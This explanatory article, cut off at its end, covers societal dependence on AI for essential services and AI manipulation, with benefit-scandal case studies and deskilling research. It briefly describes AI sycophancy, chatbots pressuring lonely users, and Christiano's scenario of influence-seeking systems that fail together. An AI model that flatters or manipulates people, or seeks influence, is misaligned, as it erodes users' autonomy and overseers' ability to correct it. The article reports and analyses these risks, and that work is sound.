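# Dependence on AI for basic needs and AI manipulation at scale: how each arises and how they make societies brittle

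## What dependence on AI and manipulation by AI mean

People or institutions depend on artificial intelligence (AI) when they cannot do something they need to do, in the time they have, without an AI system. Manipulation by AI is influence on what people believe or do that bypasses their ability to reason. Both can grow slowly out of choices that each look sensible. Researchers worry about them together because a society that could not feed, pay or treat its members without AI, and whose members also got much of their information and advice from AI, would have few ways to notice problems or fix them.

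Many of these AI systems are language models, programs that developers train on very large amounts of text and that can then answer in conversation. A chatbot is a product that runs on a language model. After the initial training, developers shape how the model behaves, often by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. This stage is called post-training. One known side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it search, send messages, place orders or make payments over many steps with little human approval. Societies can also come to depend on older and narrower software, such as programs that forecast demand or score benefit claims.

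### Use, reliance and dependence

A pharmacy that orders stock from a wholesaler every evening can go from using an AI system to relying on it, and then to depending on it. At first the pharmacist uses the system by reading its forecast and writing the order herself. Later she relies on it to place the orders and checks only a few of them. She could still order without it, because she knows which patients collect insulin on Fridays and the wholesaler still answers the telephone. Some years later she has retired, her successor has never written an order, the wholesaler accepts orders only from software, and the shelves hold two days' stock. The pharmacy now depends on the system, because if it stops, there is no workable alternative in the time available.

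The clause about time matters here because, with a month of stock in the back room, the successor could learn to order by hand and an outage would only be a nuisance. The AI system is the same in both cases, but the fallback differs. A fallback is the people, skills, equipment and procedures that can take over when the system is unavailable or wrong. It can disappear through deskilling, which is the loss of a skill because a tool now does the work, or because a supplier disconnects a telephone line. Once the fallback is gone, the pharmacy may have to keep the system even if its price doubles or its forecasts get worse. This is lock-in, a state that persists after the advantage that produced it has gone.

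Dependence matters most for essential services, those whose loss soon threatens life, health or subsistence: food, water, power, payments, health care and benefits. Even for these services, dependence is not harmful in itself. Every pharmacy depends on electricity, for example, and few people would want to change that. Dependence on AI is a reason to worry only if the arrangement is also brittle.

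### Why average reliability does not measure brittleness

A brittle system works well in normal conditions but fails widely, suddenly or for a long time when something disturbs it. Suppose a pharmacy keeps two days' stock and its ordering software works 99% of the time, which leaves about 88 hours of downtime a year. If the software is down for about 15 minutes each day, nobody notices, because the order can go out a little later. A single 88-hour outage gives the same average, but it lasts more than three and a half days, so the pharmacy runs out of stock.

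The same thing happens across sites. Suppose a city has 100 pharmacies, each with its own ordering system that fails one day in a hundred, independently of the rest. On a typical day, about one pharmacy's system fails and its patients walk to another pharmacy. The chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. In a second city, all 100 pharmacies use one supplier's system, which also fails one day in a hundred. When it fails, every pharmacy stops at once and patients have nowhere else to go. Each pharmacy's own reliability record looks the same in both cities.

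Engineers call the second city's problem a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or an error. If the city's hospitals then run short because the pharmacies did, the failure has become a cascade, spreading from one system to others that need it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that failures may become correlated instead of staying isolated where essential institutions share AI models, infrastructure or decision pipelines, but that this alone does not establish that a catastrophe would follow. Judging brittleness requires knowing how many sites fail together, how long they stay down, and what the fallback can do in the meantime. An average from a year without a serious disturbance contains almost no information about these.

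### What separates manipulation from other influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines the main terms. Persuasion is the broad category, covering any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion forcibly narrows a person's options. Nudging changes how the options are arranged, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level.

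In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out longer, so late hours bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion in the paper's narrower sense of the word, because she appeals openly to the team's own judgement. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she coerces them, but they still understand their situation and decide accordingly. If she makes that threat without the authority to carry it out, she deceives them, and so manipulates them.

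Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation differs from other kinds of influence in being hidden. Friends who show off fine martinis to someone who ought not to drink are tempting her, but she knows this and can weigh the temptation. Friends who secretly plan to fill her news feed with articles about alcohol and weight gain are manipulating her, even if every article is true and the evening ends better for it. By the same test, a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness, but not if it is open about its purpose and helps people deliberate, as a nutrition label does.

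Not everyone accepts that manipulation must be hidden. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), a review of the rival accounts for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Noggle points out that people can usually see nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure for what they are. Susser and colleagues reply that such pressure is coercion if the person cannot resist it, and that a person who can resist but gives in has simply acted on bad reasons. This seems strained, since a parent who gives in to a nagging teenager has hardly suffered coercion. Noggle's own account, from 2025, is that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a false belief, an unwarranted emotion, or a choice against one's own better judgement. He includes the last kind to account for pressure. A chatbot that openly pleads with a lonely user not to log off hides nothing,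 so it does not manipulate on Susser and colleagues' account, though it may on Noggle's.

AI also challenges the view, held by Susser and colleagues, that manipulation requires a manipulator with intentions. Noggle describes an algorithm that tests many versions of a web page and keeps whichever holds people's attention longest. It could easily settle on tricks that anyone would call manipulation if a human designer had picked them. Some philosophers say that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense. Others, including Michael Klenk, say that manipulation is influence exerted without regard for whether it shows people real reasons, which an algorithm or a careless developer can do. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) leaves out intent and defines manipulative output by its likely effect on a person's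 decision-making. This approach is the most workable for AI. Manipulation is then persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's capacity to reason, whatever anyone intended, and who is to blame is a separate question.

### Harm by process and harm by outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm done by the way a person is influenced and harm that results from the influence. Manipulation does the first kind of harm because it damages a person's autonomy or the soundness of their decisions, even if things turn out well. In their view, rational persuasion does not do this kind of harm, but it can still lead to bad outcomes. For example, an AI system might trigger an eating disorder by giving someone excellent reasons to eat more healthily.

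Regulators and developers look for different things depending on whether they consider only the outcomes of manipulation or also the process. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so its test is based on outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues also count the process. Before a release, developers can observe how a model behaves but not what will later happen to its users. Small harms to individuals may also add up to a large harm to society.

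Some philosophers would object to counting process harms at all. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is not wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, it infringes some other right. Shlomo Cohen thinks it is not even typically bad, since much everyday tact would qualify as manipulation. But his examples depend on a broad definition. The narrower definition, which requires that the influence impair reasoning, excludes many of them. A person who learns that a chatbot played on her fears to steer her medical decision has a complaint even if she recovered.

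In practice, real conversations mix good arguments with manipulation, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. In their example, a fitness coach cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. The usual measurements do not separate the two either. Persuasion experiments commonly ask people to rate their attitude from 0 to 100 and report the average change, in percentage points, compared with a control group. That number combines the effects of good arguments and manipulation, so Akbulut and colleagues, who measured such changes in their own experiments, call it "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative cues separately.

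### How the concern developed

People worried about dependence on machines long before computers could justify the worry. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. Nobody understands the whole Machine any longer. When faults appear, first in the music and later in the bathwater and the beds, people complain, then get used to them. The apparatus that repairs the Machine also needs repair. Eventually everything stops and the inhabitants die. The story already combines lost skills, a lack of alternatives and reliance on a single shared system.

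In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), welcomed automation as a release from drudgery. He also warned that a machine that learns will not necessarily decide as people would, and that people who hand it their responsibilities remain responsible.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, later added manipulation to this account. Christiano doubted that an AI catastrophe would come from a malicious system seizing power by surprise, and described two other scenarios. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at getting what it can measure, which increasingly differs from what it wants. Training a system to persuade people is easier than training it to help them find out what is true, because persuasion provides a clear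 training signal. In the second, more abrupt scenario, training produces systems that seek influence, society comes to rely on them, and they fail together at a moment of stress.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gave the two concerns the names that many later writers use. Enfeeblement occurs when a society delegates so much to machines that its own know-how withers and it can no longer run and correct itself. Eroded epistemics means that a society becomes less able to work out what is true and decide on that basis, for instance under a flood of personally tailored propaganda. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes both as systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

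*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks, which helps place these concerns among the larger fears about AI. Existential risks threaten human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. A decisive risk comes from one overwhelming event, typically a takeover by a system far more capable than people. A risk is accumulative when many smaller disruptions interact and wear down a society's resilience, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. The shock may be ordinary and may have nothing to do with AI. A related thesis, gradual disempowerment, holds that people could lose their influence over institutions as AI takes over the work those institutions need.

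An accumulative story is easy to tell but hard to test, so it helps to set out the steps. The dependence chain starts when organisations delegate tasks in essential services to AI. Staff then lose the skills to do those tasks, other fallbacks decay, and going back becomes slow and expensive. Because many services share a few suppliers, one failure affects many of them at once. The manipulation chain starts when a system that converses well changes what individuals believe. Training for approval may teach it to do so by flattery or pressure, and some users become attached to it. When enough individuals shift in the same direction, the views of the whole population shift. The two chains would meet if people who could no longer manage without AI also relied on it to judge whether it was serving them well.

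Sienicki and Sienicki say that each step in such a chain needs its own argument, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. Delegation proves little about the other steps as long as people keep the power to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

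## How essential services come to run on AI

An organisation can hand a task to AI gradually. It may start by taking a system's advice and remove the option of doing the task manually only years later, in a separate decision about costs. Engineers graded such handovers long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels named after the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch and press an emergency stop. These scales grade how freely a machine acts, so a scale for dependence needs a further stage where people can no longer do the work without the machine.

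### Four stages of delegation

Take a health insurer whose nurses decide, before a hospital treatment starts, whether the insurer will pay for it.

In the first stage, AI advises by summarising each request and suggesting an answer, and a nurse reads the file and decides. The insurer buys the system because it is cheap and saves reading time. The insurer loses very little, perhaps only the nurses' habit of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. If the system goes down, the nurses work more slowly.

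In the second stage, AI decides and a nurse approves, which appeals to insurers because it is faster. A nurse who handles 60 requests in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If the system drafts the decisions and the insurer raises her quota to 200, she has less than two and a half minutes, which is enough to read the draft but not the file. The insurer still has a human decision on record, but much less checking behind it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" as an open design problem for the approver's role.

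In the third stage, AI acts and people monitor it. The system sends out approvals and refusals itself while a few nurses watch the totals and read a sample. Competition pushes insurers this way because hospitals prefer an insurer that answers in seconds. Staff shortages, real or claimed, also push them this way. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2026, Siemens presented industrial AI as an answer to a shortage of manufacturing workers, citing more than 400,000 open jobs. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, compares this with the 7.6 million Americans unemployed in February and argues that a shortage in one sector can help justify cutting staff much more widely. At this stage, the insurer loses the chance to stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, because a nurse sees a bad refusal only if it turns up in her sample or the patient complains.

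In the fourth stage, the insurer closes the manual route. It no longer employs nurses who can decide a request from scratch, and hospitals can submit requests only through software. Keeping both routes costs more than keeping one, and in a normal year the manual one looks idle. Rohde observes that labour is among the most visible costs on a balance sheet, while the judgement that leaves with the staff does not appear in any account until something breaks. His paper is conceptual and draws mainly on software companies, so it makes this sequence plausible for an insurer but does not show how often it happens. Once the manual route closes, the insurer loses its fallback and, in time, the skill to run it. The insurer may still have the authority to switch the system off, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such authority can remain after every workable alternative is gone.

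A plan for Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, comes close to the fourth stage. In late 2025 Guardian Australia reported, from an internal briefing, that a computer program would generate participants' support plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. The NDIA, the agency that runs the scheme, promises fairer and more consistent budgets and a phased start from mid-2026 in *a new way of planning*. Consistency is a benefit, since two people with the same needs should not get different budgets because they met different planners. But according to People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’*, the tribunal that hears appeals could not change a plan either, and could only send it back to the original decision-maker for reassessment. A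 person with an unusual disability would then have trouble finding anyone with the power to correct her budget, whether or not the program uses AI.

### A test of dependence

Whether a service depends on an AI system can be judged by how soon harm follows if the system stops, whether there is a substitute, how long switching takes, and whether anyone would notice a wrong output.

The answers fit together as lengths of time. Let H be the time from a failure to serious harm, D the time until someone notices the failure, and S the time it takes to get a substitute working. The service depends on the system if

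D + S > H

because harm then arrives before the substitute does. If no substitute exists, S has no limit. The fourth question matters because the best fallback is useless while nobody knows that they need it.

Financial regulators in Britain already require firms to estimate something like H. A firm must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the most disruption it could tolerate. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a tolerance measured only in hours of downtime suits AI badly, because AI often fails without stopping. His example is a lender whose credit-scoring model meets a new group of customers. The model scores every application on time and every monitor shows green, but its decisions grow less accurate. D could be months for this lender. By contrast, the failure was obvious without statistical analysis when JPMorgan Chase's nationwide banking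 services went down in November 2026, during a run of outages described in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026).

Shelby also sorts AI systems by how replaceable they are. Some can be replaced by another model or supplier. Others can be replaced by a manual process or fixed rules, though the service is reduced. The rest have no viable fallback, so the service stops when they do. He warns that organisations put systems in the wrong group because they count fallbacks that exist only on paper. Human staff count as a fallback only if the organisation still employs enough of them, they still know how to do the work, and they practise it. Otherwise S is the time needed to recruit and train people.

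A supermarket that uses software to reorder stock might hold two days' supply of milk and bread and two weeks' supply of tins, so H is about two days. If the software stops, staff can repeat last week's order and correct it by eye for the few hundred products that matter most. If the depot accepts typed orders, S is a few hours. Staff would notice wrong orders within a day, from gaps on the shelves or piles of unsold lettuce, so D is about a day. D plus S is then little more than a day, which is less than H, so the store relies on the software without depending on it. If the depot, like the pharmacy's wholesaler, accepted orders only from software and needed a week to set up an alternative, the store would depend on its software.

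For benefits eligibility, the answers are nearly the opposite. H depends on whether existing payments continue by default, a rule that has nothing to do with AI. If they do, a week's stoppage delays new claims and harms few other people. If every payment needs fresh confirmation, harm starts on the next payday. Claimants have little money to spare. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that Australia's Job Seeker Payment is usually A$715.10 to A$836.50 a fortnight, against an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult.

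Caseworkers could replace the software only if the office had enough of them. Suppose it has 100,000 cases to review each month and a caseworker can review eight a day, or 160 a month. The office would need 625 caseworkers. If it has kept 100, they can review 16,000 cases a month while the office spends months hiring and training the rest.

For a benefit office, wrong outputs from its software are worse than a stoppage. A family that wrongly loses its benefit knows at once, but the office can't tell a wrongful refusal from a correct one and even counts it as a saving. Unlike a supermarket, which suffers from its own mistakes, the office leaves the people it harms to prove that it made one. It could therefore get through a long stoppage if it kept paying benefits, yet do serious harm while its software runs without interruption.

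### How far delegation has gone

Figures on "AI" in essential services often mix language models with older automation, but a survey of British finance roughly separates them. Shelby reports that the survey, published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, found that about three quarters of firms already used AI and another tenth planned to within three years. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up about a sixth of the uses, and narrower systems made up the rest. More than half of the uses involved some autonomous decision-making, but firms described only a small fraction as fully autonomous.

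That puts many uses at the second or third stage. The survey does not show how many are essential, since it counts a tool that writes marketing emails the same as one that blocks suspicious payments. It is also nearly two years old. Shelby describes a hypothetical but realistic case in which a firm replaces the fixed rules that screen payments with a machine-learning model and then retires the rules. The firm reaches the fourth stage when it retires the rules, though customers cannot see any difference.

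Electricity grids have used automatic controls for decades to hold their frequency steady, because people cannot react fast enough. Those controls follow engineering rules and do not learn from data. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) lists monitoring, predictive maintenance (forecasting which part will fail), anomaly detection and decision support as promised benefits of AI and robotic systems in infrastructure. Most of these can stay at the first stage, in which software warns an engineer, who decides whether to act, for example by closing a valve. But a list of promised benefits is weaker evidence of adoption than a count of the water plants and control rooms that routinely use AI. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security risks of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, recommends that operators limit AI's authority over high-risk or irreversible actions, and keep those actions observable,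 reversible and open to human takeover.

Food retailers have long used forecasting software to reorder stock with little human input, so parts of the food supply may have reached the third stage before chatbots existed. It is harder to tell which stage farming has reached. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) warn in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that AI can erode local knowledge and that early choices of technology can limit later ones. Their agriculture case study, one of three, draws on only two expert interviews, so it can illustrate how a farm might become dependent on AI but cannot show how many have.

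Health care uses both narrow systems, such as software that flags a suspected stroke on a scan, and language models, such as those that draft a doctor's notes from a recorded conversation. Both normally leave the decision to a clinician. AI has a larger role in some insurance approvals. The US Medicare agency designed a six-state trial, to start in January 2026, in which technology companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments, but a clinician must make any refusal. Formally, this is the second stage, but how much protection it gives depends on how much time the clinician has to review each request.

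Air traffic controllers and emergency dispatchers use software all day, but a person normally still gives the clearance or sends the ambulance. Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners tells pilots to climb or descend without involving a controller, but it follows logic that engineers fixed and tested in advance. If a controller's radar fails, controllers can switch to procedures that space aircraft further apart. Fewer planes fly, and in Shelby's terms the service degrades instead of stopping.

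Individuals also delegate to AI, and they need no budget approval to do so. Origo's *Világszerte leállt a ChatGPT, a Grok és a Claude* (2026) reports a 2026 survey by the insurer NN Biztosító, which found that nearly half of adult internet users in Hungary have asked an AI application a health question at least once. The figure does not show how often they ask or whether they act on the answers, and it is weak evidence about other populations.

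The four questions also apply to individuals. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is only using it if they can see a doctor tomorrow, but may depend on it if no doctor is within reach. In legal and money matters, the deadline often sets H. A tenant who has 14 days to answer an eviction notice and no money for a lawyer has no time to recover if a chatbot tells her she has 30 days.

### Wrongful decisions without an outage

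Governments had cut people off from subsistence by computer before language models arrived, and the computers were working at the time.

For several years the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to pick out childcare-benefit claims that might be fraudulent. The authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 recipients as deliberate fraudsters and, under a zero-tolerance policy, demanded repayments that drove many parents into financial ruin. A witness at the later parliamentary hearings said, "They were not automated decisions. Someone purposefully made that decision," according to NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). The National Ombudsman had been publishing warnings about the harsh fraud policy since 2010.

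*Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, published by the Dutch House of Representatives, blames the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts in its main conclusion. So the algorithm helped choose the suspects, and people and laws determined what happened to them next. People were involved at every later step and for years did not stop the process, which is evidence against the idea that human approval is a sufficient safeguard.

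Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed useful human checks from the recovery of overpaid social security. Its system took a person's annual income from tax records, averaged it over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight on benefits and send her a debt notice. She would then have to disprove the debt with old payslips, although a caseworker could have settled the matter by phoning her employer.

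The scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people. The New Daily (2026) reports that some went without food or took their own lives, and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. Putting it right has taken far longer than the scheme lasted. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation only in June 2026. The scheme's calculation was a division by 26, which does not require AI. But a royal commission report quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

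Australia's next case was smaller but harder to spot. Until April 2022, officials had to reduce or cancel payments to job seekers who repeatedly missed appointments or other requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the rules so that officials had to consider each person's circumstances and decide whether to cancel at all, but nobody changed the computer system to match. According to Information Age, the system cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure, and officials did not make the newly required decision.

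The Ombudsman found that 964 people lost their payments unlawfully in this way. Another 45 had their payments cancelled automatically after the department had ordered a pause. Quality checks at two agencies missed the error, and the pause came only in July 2024, more than two years after the law changed. Under the dependence test, D was very long, even though an official was involved in the process throughout. According to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the department now plans to remove automated decisions where the law requires it and to compensate people.

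In the most recent case, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), dropped a check because it was short of staff. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. To find claimants who had moved abroad, it matched their records against Home Office travel data. It knew the data could be misleading, since some bookings might be for trips that passengers had cancelled. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore looked first for signs that a claimant still had a job in Britain. This check cleared 12% of the matches before anyone lost money.

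HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had planned to use for the full rollout in August 2025. It used temporary staff instead, and moved the employment check to the end of the process because it judged the check too complicated for them. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and in each one suspended payments before asking for evidence. Many people who had travelled within Europe received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Northern Ireland residents who flew out and came home across the land border with Ireland looked as if they had never returned. Only 38% of the cases HMRC investigated proved ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. The National Audit Office's summary of the findings says that over 8,000 genuine claimants had their payments suspended without warning.

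HMRC noticed the problem within about two months, because claimants phoned and newspapers reported their stories. It then changed the process within two to four weeks. The exercise still produced an estimated £60 million in gross savings, and the auditors want HMRC to keep using such data. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), welcomed the auditors' report in a letter to MPs and wrote that the work needs proper safeguards.

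Neither the auditors nor the Ombudsman describes these systems as AI, so the cases cannot show that AI makes wrongful decisions more common, and it might even reduce them. A language model that could read employment records reliably might have done the check that HMRC thought too hard for temporary staff. But it would also lower the cost of opening 200,000 enquiries instead of 24,000, and a refusal in fluent, confident prose may be harder to challenge than a bad average. Either way, a lot depends on who bears the loss while the facts are uncertain. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments, so a false match could mean only some paperwork for a family that would have lost its child benefit a few months earlier.

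## How people lose the skills to work without AI

HMRC's child benefit checks suffered because the agency could not get enough experienced staff. Automation can cause the same shortage even if nobody leaves, because staff who no longer do a task get worse at it and new staff never learn it.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In this account, a designer who considers people unreliable automates as much of a job as possible and leaves the operator whatever proved too hard to automate. The operator must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both tasks require skills that the operator used to maintain by doing the routine work that the machine now does.

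Suppose an operator has spent years controlling the temperature of a chemical process by hand. She can move it to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, and the process settles quickly. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sends the temperature swinging around the target. The sense of timing fades without practice, so after some years of watching a screen, the operator may perform like a beginner herself. She also now takes over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and she cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction.

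The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, since people recall most easily what they use often. She also lacks a picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once doesn't have time to do this.

Watching the system is no easier. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event for them, but somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators must also judge whether the computer has decided correctly, even though the company installed it because it decides faster or better than they do.

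These problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because operators who take over once in several years don't stay in practice the way they would if it failed every week. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also suspected that the plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If the same holds for AI, an organisation that tests its fallback soon after adopting a system will get a reassuring result, because the people who step in learned the job before the system arrived.

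The same argument applies to office work. If the health insurer's AI settles the ordinary requests and passes the odd ones to nurses, the nurses no longer see the hundreds of ordinary cases that taught them to recognise an odd one. Bainbridge wanted computers to decide by methods that an operator could follow. Language models seem to offer this because, unlike the control systems she described, they can explain a decision in words. However, *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) warns that detailed explanations can overload people and make them more likely to accept whatever the system recommends. The paper synthesises other research and adds no new data.

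### Why skilled people stop checking

People who still have their skills can also miss a machine's mistakes. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the experimental research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey use the term "automation complacency" for poor monitoring of an automated system. They found that it occurs mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. They also describe automation bias, in which people follow a system's wrong advice or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

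In the dependence test, complacency lengthens D, the time until someone notices a failure, because a nurse who approves drafts without reading the files can miss bad decisions. She could still decide a request herself if the system visibly stopped. Deskilling removes that ability, so it lengthens S, the time it takes to get a substitute working. It can also lengthen D if the nurse no longer recognises a bad decision when she reads one.

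Much of the evidence on AI comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors working with AI, including experiments in which their accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weakly designed ones.

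Complacency may also set in within a working day. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* analysed 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital, about half of which used software that marks possible polyps on the screen. With the software, the detection rate was 49.9% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without it, the rate stayed at about 40% all day, so the software's benefit disappeared after the first three procedures. Skills don't fade within hours, so the decline probably reflects reduced attention, perhaps because doctors tire of the alerts.

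### Experienced doctors and pilots

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-marking software in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from roughly the three months before the software's introduction and 648 from the three months after. The share of examinations that detected at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

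Each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years of experience. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says it would be surprising if they had lost a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. He also points to their workload. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they cannot tell whether the doctors were rushing.

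There are other reasons for caution. Detection fell most at the centres with the highest initial rates, which one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after, although there were so few that the study could have missed a real difference. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work under both conditions in random order.

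No such trial has settled the matter, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) comes closer and reports a null result. The study followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is often used in Norway in place of the adenoma detection rate. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. It rose from the first phase to the last for three of the six and fell for the other three.

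The Norwegian study does not show that the Polish finding was a fluke, because it could have missed a loss nearly as large. The confidence interval for its experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after doctors began using AI, though doctors may improve for other reasons over that long.

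If the loss is temporary, the Polish doctors had probably got into the habit of looking less carefully, which is closer to complacency than to deskilling. In that case, they would perform worst when the software failed without warning and would recover during a long outage.

Pilots have long worked with automation, and they seem to keep some skills better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner, Jonathan Schooler and two colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a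 failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks.

Manual skills may therefore last better than thinking skills, which is a concern for work that consists mostly of judgement. But the study is small, and it did not test the same pilots before they had flown highly automated aircraft. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) fits a mathematical model of skill loss by treating the share of pilots who failed such tasks as a fall in average skill. That reading is too strong, because a pilot's failure today does not show how well he would have done twenty years ago.

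### Learners who never acquire the skill

An experienced doctor whose detection rate slips still has decades of knowledge to recover, but a student who had AI do the exercises never gained that knowledge. Employers can measure deskilling as a decline from an earlier level, but they have no earlier level to compare against when someone never learned the skill.

The largest relevant experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), divided nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school into three groups for mathematics practice. One group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to the language model GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and notes. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum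 in each of three grades.

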